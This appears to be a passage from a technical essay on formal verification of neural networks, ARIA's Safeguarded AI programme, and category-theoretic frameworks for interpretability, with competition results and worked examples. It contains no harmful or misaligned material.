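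The completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to $2^{100}$ on/off patterns to consider, about $10^{30}$. One benchmark in the verification competition converts logical puzzles into ReLU networks. Each puzzle asks whether its variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. A puzzle with $v$ variables and $c$ conditions needs only $c + 2v$ hidden units. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle, and no known method does that.

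The language also excludes networks with functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as softmax. Boisseau and Piedeleu leave equational reasoning about neural networks to future work, and two years later Piedeleu and Zanasi still said only that the language may be used to model ReLU networks. The language provides a precise foundation for such proofs, but it can't yet compete with the specialised verifiers.

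### How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys fixed rules in given situations | 186 of 186 |
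| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels don't change the class | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify, since the largest network had a perfect result while much smaller ones did not. Difficulty also depends on which problems are chosen. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed images that a simple method could already verify.

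The networks in the competition are still far smaller than today's large language models. Even Gopher, an older language model, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classified about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

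Training can make proofs easier, at a cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained on CIFAR-10 with a method meant to make robustness provable. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images:

| Network and allowed change to each colour value | Correct (%) | Correct and proved robust (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2 levels out of 255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
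| Wide, 2 levels | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| Standard width, 8 levels | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| Wide, 8 levels | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |

Requiring robustness to larger changes greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. With changes of two levels, the verifier proved the wide network robust on fewer images than the standard one, but it ran out of time more often on the wide network. If both networks are robust on all their undecided images, the wide network is robust on 74.61 per cent of images and the standard one on 72.62 per cent. A network that is harder to verify may therefore be more robust.

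Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, the winner had one incorrect result, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955, which its developer partly blamed on a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Rounding can cause subtler errors, because many verifiers model networks with exact numbers, while computers run them with rounded ones. Near the boundary between classes, the two can give different results. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check. Such checks would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. It had no incorrect results in the main track, but this doesn't prove that its code is correct.

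### Checking equations between networks

The equations for image editors involve more than one network. Undoability, for instance, uses put twice and get once. The competition's original specification language couldn't describe several networks, or several uses of one, so designers had to merge them into one network first. The 2026 version can describe them separately. The equations will normally still need a tolerance, because training rarely makes their two sides exactly equal.

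One of the older, merged problems closely resembles PutGet. A generator receives a distance and draws a camera image with a vehicle that far ahead. A discriminator uses the image to estimate the distance, and the verifier checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance for a small range of inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

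A proof of this property doesn't guarantee that a person would see the vehicle at the right distance. The generator could draw a mark that misleads the discriminator, as the decorating editor misled `get`. Verification can exclude rare violations of an equation, but not an unwanted function that satisfies it exactly.

### Safeguarded AI and languages for specifications

For a larger system, engineers must describe the surroundings as well as the network. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded category theorists to develop languages for this through a programme that began in mid-2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the theory teams are to define the syntax and meaning of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. A proof certificate is an argument that a computer can check efficiently,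 even if it was hard to find. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists work led by Nicola Gambino on profunctors, which generalise functors, and work led by Paweł Sobociński on specification and modelling languages. ARIA also funded a project on axiomatic theories of string diagrams.

The programme changed direction in late 2025. It had planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to its mathematical tools. One reason ARIA (2025) gave for the new focus was to protect critical computer systems,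 and it cited earlier American work showing that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. ARIA later described a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, when Ammann took over from the programme's first director, known as davidad.

The change increased the investment in category theory. Ammann describes the programme's bet as "categorical and diagrammatic foundations", because circuits, string diagrams and many other modelling languages all consist of objects connected according to rules. A common language could let engineers combine models that now use incompatible notations. In May 2026, the programme still aimed to produce a reference definition of the languages and a library of results about composing them. The funding shows that the agency finds the idea promising, but it is not evidence that the languages work in practice.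 The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Behaviour that nobody can write as a formula

The case for formal verification is strongest where people can already say precisely what they want, for example that an aircraft must follow collision-avoidance rules or that a power line must not exceed its limits. Ammann argues that AI now writes software much faster than people can check it, and that AI could also help to produce the missing proofs. If an AI system writes a conventional program together with a proof, a small checker can test the proof, and no one has to understand the AI system or verify its weights to show that the program meets its specification.

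Many other goals have no known formal statement. For example, rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change how a chatbot classifies it, but nobody has a formula for "the same meaning". The competition's sentence benchmark uses a substitute. For each sentence, its designers generated rewordings automatically and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, treated as a point. They then drew the smallest box containing these points and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the box.

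The winner settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Each answer is correct for the box, but how much we can learn from it about meaning depends on how the designers built the box.

Ammann recognises part of this difficulty. She argues that as verification improves, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine these more carefully. The programme therefore supports work to help people express goals that they know only partly or find hard to put into words, and seeks ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks. Starting with cybersecurity makes the problem easier, because programmers can state many security requirements exactly, but it leaves open how to handle harder cases such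 as the face editor.

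## What do the diagrams reveal about a model that is already trained?

Most people who want to understand a neural network have a finished model with fixed weights, not one they trained from equations. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address this case, since it works only from tasks to behaviour. Other researchers start from the finished model and use string diagrams to describe what happens inside it.

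Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers can look up every weight and compute every intermediate value, but millions of numbers don't amount to an explanation. According to Gauderis and colleagues, researchers usually break the network into simpler parts, propose a description of each part and then test the descriptions. A string diagram can record precisely how the network is broken into parts.

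### A diagram, its functions and its labels

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) defines a compositional model as a diagram together with the functor that fills in its wires and boxes. These determine what the model computes, but not what its parts mean to a person. An interpretation supplies that meaning by assigning human terms to some of the wires, boxes and values, for example "brightness" to a wire, "dark" to the value 0 and "bright" to the value 1.

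These labels depend on both the wire and the value. If one wire stands for brightness and another for size, 0.5 means something different on each, although the functor assigns the real numbers to both. An interpretation may also leave parts of the model without labels.

Some models come with all the labels one could want. Tull and colleagues give an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a points system for predicting whether someone released from prison will be convicted again within two years:

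| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 earlier arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 earlier arrests | 1 |
| An earlier arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

In the diagram, each condition is a box, and a last box adds up the points. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, and you can see which two boxes contributed. A decision tree is just as easy to follow, because each box checks a yes-or-no condition. In a linear model, each weight measures how strongly an input is associated with the output, but people usually call the model interpretable only if few of its weights are nonzero.

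A neural network has an equally exact diagram. Its inputs may be pixels and its outputs named classes, but the wires in between usually have no known meaning. This is also true of transformers, although Tull and colleagues mention evidence that single attention heads sometimes respond to grammatical features, which would justify labelling them. So drawing a model doesn't make it interpretable. Somebody still has to find the labels, and the functor doesn't help with that.

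Labelled diagrams support short arguments. For instance, if no path leads from an input to an output, the input can't affect that output. A path doesn't guarantee an effect, though, because the effects along it may cancel.

### When does an explanation fit?

A label can simply be wrong. Gauderis and colleagues therefore compare two ways of explaining a box. One, $I_S$, starts from the box in the diagram, and the other, $I_C$, starts from the function that the box computes. If $[\![\cdot]\!]$ is the model's functor, the two explanations have to agree:

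$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!].$$

Suppose a researcher labels a box "edge detector" because it sits in an early layer of an image classifier. If the box's weights compute average brightness instead, the label violates this condition. Giving two different labels to boxes that compute the same function also violates it. Read literally, the condition would also forbid labelling one number "brightness" and another "size", so it needs the rule from Tull and colleagues that a label depends on the wire.

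Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, because one could label every box "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues also require that one can rebuild each box's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $I_C^*$ turns explanations back into functions and $d$ measures the distance between functions, then every box $f$ must satisfy

$$d\big([\![f]\!],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \leq \varepsilon.$$

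They call this compositional faithfulness. For example, if a box multiplies its input by 4.98, the explanation "multiplies by 5" is off by at most 0.02 for inputs between 0 and 1. The explanation "a mathematical function" fails because it doesn't specify which function to build.

If the tolerance is zero, anyone who can rebuild every part can also rebuild the whole. Gauderis and colleagues say this is always true, but with a nonzero tolerance the errors can grow, as they did in the earlier chain of three networks. A researcher who has checked every part therefore still has to check the complete explanation.

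### Separating two tangled functions

Among the faithful explanations, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest, measured in bits. Nobody has an agreed way to measure the length of an explanation in a person's mind, so they use a substitute for a model $M$ with diagram $D$:

$$L(M, I_S) = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{L^{\text{rep}}(M)} + L^{\text{int}}(M, I_C).$$

The first term is the length of the description of the wiring, and the sum is the length of the descriptions of the functions in the boxes. Together they are the representation complexity, $L^{\text{rep}}$. The last term, the interpretation complexity, is the length of the description needed to relate those functions to human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is at least the length of the shortest description of the explanation. Reducing the total therefore lowers an upper bound on that length,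 but doesn't necessarily make the explanation itself shorter.

One can reduce it by redrawing the model with different boxes while keeping its function the same. If this doesn't increase the representation complexity, the new diagram is a compressive refinement of the old one.

Here is a small example that is not in the paper. A network first computes the sum and difference of its inputs, $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$. It then does the same to $u$ and $v$, so its outputs are $u + v = 2x_1$ and $u - v = 2x_2$. The input $(3, 5)$ gives $u = 8$ and $v = -2$, and then the outputs 6 and 10.

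```
x1 ──[     ]── u ──[     ]── 2·x1            x1 ──[ ×2 ]── 2·x1
     [ mix ]       [ mix ]            =
x2 ──[     ]── v ──[     ]── 2·x2            x2 ──[ ×2 ]── 2·x2
```

On the left, paths lead from both inputs to both outputs, so the two functions look tangled. On the right, it is obvious that each output depends on only one input. The outputs are the same for every possible input. (If the network applied a nonlinear function to $u$ and $v$, the terms would usually not cancel like this.)

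In their example, Gauderis and colleagues use a simple code with 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 for each weight. The left diagram has two boxes, six wires and four different weights to describe, since both boxes are the same, so it takes $8 \cdot 16 + 4 \cdot 8 = 160$ bits. The right diagram has two boxes, four wires and one weight, so it takes $6 \cdot 16 + 8 = 104$ bits.

One example is a linear classifier that recognises two animals and two colours from 64 features. Drawn as a single box, it takes 2,096 bits to describe. A diagram with separate parts for animals and colours, in which the colour part also reads the animal part's hidden values, takes 1,824 bits. The function doesn't use that connection, so it can be deleted, which shortens the description to 1,744 bits.

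A shorter diagram is not always easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore state a parsimony criterion, by which a refined model $M'$ has a total length no greater than that of $M$ if and only if

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\geq\; L^{\text{int}}(M', I_C) - L^{\text{int}}(M, I_C).$$

In the tangled example, the left-hand side is 56 bits. Doubling a number is about as easy to explain as sums and differences, so the separated diagram is the better choice. It would not have been if its boxes had contained functions that took 100 extra bits to explain.

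The criterion rearranges the definition of total length, so it is correct. But it is hard to apply because the right-hand side depends on the person who needs the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing the code for models so that a shorter one is never harder to interpret. Every compressive refinement then meets the criterion. But this guarantee depends on knowing which models people find easier to interpret, which is what we want to find out. Gauderis and colleagues propose starting with codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models.

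They base their hopes for this on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge. Their theorems don't assume it. If it is false for some network, the search for a shorter description with a suitable code should fail, which would be informative. They also cite a result that every efficiently computable function splits into a polynomial number of functions of a few variables each. This makes it reasonable to look for diagrams of manageable size, but a polynomial number can still be in the millions, and the result doesn't provide labels.

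Gauderis and colleagues don't test any of this on trained networks. They choose the sizes in their classifier by hand and leave automatic refinement to future work.

### What a refinement has to preserve

In the strict definition, a refinement must replace each old box by an arrangement of new boxes with the same function. The separation of the tangled network doesn't qualify, because no arrangement of doubling boxes can add two inputs. It meets only a looser standard, which compares the complete diagrams. Gauderis and colleagues use this distinction to sort existing methods:

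| Method | What has to stay the same | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affect an output | Nothing, since there is no new diagram | Different mechanisms for the same function |
| Treating each attention head as a unit | The original diagram | Units that span several heads or share one |
| Transcoders, which replace a component by a sparser one | Each component's function, within a tolerance | Patterns spread across components |
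| Attribution graphs, which trace influences through a simpler replacement model | The function of the whole, within a tolerance | Which original component does what |
| Transformers trained with few nonzero weights | Nothing, since this is a new model | How an existing model works |

Researchers developed these methods without the categorical framework, but the framework makes the trade-off between them explicit. A method that follows the original components closely can't find a simpler structure that cuts across them, while one that ignores them may describe a mechanism the network doesn't use.

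The tangled network and the separated diagram always give the same outputs for the same inputs. But adding 1 to $u$ inside the tangled network raises both outputs by 1, and changing a single wire in the separated diagram can't do this. To decide whether the separated diagram describes the network's mechanism, we therefore need to compare what happens when we change values inside each one.

### Interventions that have to match

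Causal abstraction makes this comparison. A simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if interventions on the detailed model have the effects that the simple model predicts. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring several versions of this idea into one categorical framework. Let $\tau$ translate detailed values into simple ones. If $Q_L$ is the detailed model's behaviour under an intervention and $Q_H$ is the simple model's behaviour under the matching one, then

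$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau.$$

When this holds for every intervention considered, the translations form a natural transformation, the same kind of compatible family of functions that appeared in the Yoneda lemma.

Lorenz and Tull illustrate it with an example from earlier work, in which 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The simple model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes, which takes at least 50 votes. Suppose the groups have 20, 10 and 15 yes votes, 45 altogether, so the petition fails. Now intervene so that exactly 28 people in the first group vote yes:

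```
99 individual votes ──── fix the first 33 votes, ────> total of 53
                         28 of them as yes
        │                                                  │
 count each group                                  compare with 50
        ↓                                                  ↓
   (20, 10, 15) ──── set the first count to 28 ────> petition passes
```

Both paths end with the petition passing. All 237,336 ways to choose the 28 voters correspond to the same intervention on the simple model. Fixing just one person's vote has no counterpart, because the simple model has no variable for an individual vote.

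The square would not commute if one voter's vote counted twice. Suppose this voter is in the first group and the group counts are 17, 16 and 16. The petition passes if the voter says yes, but fails if the voter says no and someone else in the group says yes instead, so no simple model that keeps only the three counts could predict the result.

Arbitrary interventions on a neural network can produce internal values that never occur in practice, so researchers often use interchange interventions instead. They run the network on one input, save some of its internal values and insert them during a run on another input. Lorenz and Tull formalise the resulting test, which is weaker because it covers only values that the network itself produces.

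We can try this on the tangled network, where the input $(1, 1)$ gives $u = 2$, $v = 0$ and outputs $(2, 2)$. If we replace $u$ with $8$, its value in the run on $(3, 5)$, the outputs become $(8, 8)$. In the separated diagram, replacing the first input's value with the one from that run would give $(6, 2)$, and replacing the second's would give $(2, 10)$, so $u$ doesn't correspond to either input's value.

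But we can also look at combinations of the hidden values. Let $a = (u + v)/2$ and $b = (u - v)/2$. If we take $a = 3$ from the run on $(3, 5)$ and keep $b = 1$, then $u = 4$ and $v = 2$, and the outputs are $(6, 2)$, as the separated diagram predicts. So that diagram does describe the mechanism, provided we match its wires to combinations of hidden values instead of single ones. Lorenz and Tull give a formal account of such "distributed" abstractions.

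Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, one can match any neural network to any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. Intuitively, a powerful enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself. A commuting square is therefore weak evidence about a network if the translation is complicated. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as the one from $u$ and $v$ to $a$ and $b$, because they suspect that networks store features linearly. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance a translation's simplicity against its accuracy.

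Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter kind of abstraction, where a square has to commute for each component of the simple model as well as for each intervention. They don't yet know how often realistic examples satisfy it. Error is another open problem, since the squares for real networks will commute only approximately. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes measuring error so that the error of a composite abstraction is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. For example, composing abstractions with errors of 0.02 and 0.03 gives an error of at most 0.05.

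### Interpretability as symmetry

Lorenz and Tull compare one model with another. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, instead compare a model with a person's mental model of it. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability don't tell researchers how to test it or design for it, and propose four conditions:

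- **Inference equivariance:** the person can predict the model's outputs. Translating the input into the person's terms and applying the mental model has to give the same result as applying the real model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance:** the model reduces its input to a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the translation preserves which objects a concept applies to. Translating "black" as the French "noir" does this, but translating it as "un" does not.
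- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of models that the person can reason about.

The natural test is whether someone can predict the model's outputs, but nobody could try every input. There are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about $10^{30}$. (Barbiero and colleagues write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the usual estimate is around $10^{80}$.) Information invariance is meant to help. If five yes-or-no features contain everything the model needs from the image, a table of 32 rows covers every case.

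Structural invariance makes interpretability depend on the person. Barbiero and colleagues consider a model whose prediction depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't represent it. In any weighted sum plus a constant, the scores for $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the same total as the scores for $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The model gives both inputs in the first pair one score and both in the second pair a different score, so its totals differ. A researcher who also uses the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can represent the model exactly, so it is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

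Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that the four conditions are enough, and they support this with small constructed examples but no experiments. They sensibly answer the objection that interpretability depends on the user by including the user in the definition. But they take the user's set of possible mental models as given, and finding out what it contains would be a large part of any real test. Gauderis and colleagues argue that conditions this strict are difficult to apply to an existing black-box model, which may satisfy none of them. Barbiero and colleagues exclude sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in trained networks, because they say these lack the required structure. Their proposal is therefore more useful for designing new models than for explaining existing ones.

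### Diagrams that turn into code

Pietro Barbiero pursues the design of new models in a later paper. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, adapts Penrose's notation to networks that are meant to be interpretable from the start. An array is a circle with one leg for each of its axes, and joining two legs again means summing over a shared index. Each such diagram corresponds to one call of PyTorch's `einsum` function. For example, joining a matrix $A$ to a vector $b$ along the index $i$ gives

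```
h = einsum('ij,i->j', A, b)
```

If $A$ has the rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$ and $b = (1, 10)$, the result is $(1 + 30,\; 2 + 40) = (31, 42)$.

Barbiero's main case study is Steerling-8B, which he describes as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The model scores many concepts, keeps the highest-scoring ones and represents the text partly in terms of them. Barbiero draws its key components in one diagram and translates them into 33 lines of code. He reports that the diagram clearly shows that Steerling-8B is a residual model.

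Near the end, the code also subtracts the concepts' combined contribution from the internal values, which leaves a remainder, and then adds the same contribution back. He doesn't discuss this, but as written the two steps cancel, so the last layer receives the same values whichever concepts the model has selected. The split can still be useful, because someone could edit the concepts between the two steps, or measure how much they and the remainder each contribute to the output. If the output depends mostly on the remainder, the concepts explain little, and only measurements on the trained model could show whether it does.

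Like the earlier diagrams of attention, this one describes the architecture. It would look the same if all the weights were random, so it can't show what the model has learned. Barbiero offers no experiments on whether people understand or build models better with this notation. He acknowledges that nonlinear functions and steps such as keeping only the highest scores need special additions, and that diagrams of full-sized models quickly become unwieldy.

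### Does the mechanism matter if the behaviour is right?

CyberCat Institute would rather specify what a network should do than study how it does it. This seems reasonable for the tangled network, which always gives the same outputs as two separate doubling boxes, so anyone who only uses it can ignore the difference.

The difference matters when someone changes the network. If an engineer removes $v$ to save memory, the input $(3, 5)$ gives $(8, 8)$, and both outputs are wrong. Removing one of the two doubling boxes would leave the other output correct.

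A more serious problem is that people can test a model on only some of its possible inputs. In CoinRun, running to the right and heading for the coin looked identical on the training levels. The two strategies would need different internal computations, since one depends on where the coin is and the other doesn't. Examining the agent's internals might therefore have revealed which strategy it had learned, even before anyone moved the coin. A method that explains only the observed behaviour would have given both strategies the same explanation.

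Studying the internals doesn't automatically avoid this weakness, though. Gauderis and colleagues let researchers measure faithfulness on naturally occurring data alone. For the earlier network whose output dropped to 0 just above 1, the explanation "multiplies by 5" would be perfectly faithful on inputs between 0 and 1 and wrong beyond them. But looking inside gives us access to the weights. If a part is small enough, we can use them to work out its function for every input, as we did for the tangled network, and a verifier can sometimes do the same for larger parts.

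There is a good case for studying mechanisms, but whether category theory helps to find them is a separate question. Tull and colleagues and Lorenz and Tull mainly contribute definitions and proofs, and the papers on compositional interpretability, symmetries and tensor diagrams don't report new discoveries about trained networks. Fan and colleagues did look inside their trained face editor, but they used an ordinary linear classifier.

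The closest example is Taylor's 2024 work, which, according to Barbiero, uses Penrose's notation to reverse-engineer parts of trained transformers, including induction heads. An induction head is a mechanism, learned in training, that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Other researchers had already described induction heads by 2022, and Taylor built on informal flowcharts from 2021, so the notation made an existing explanation of them more precise.
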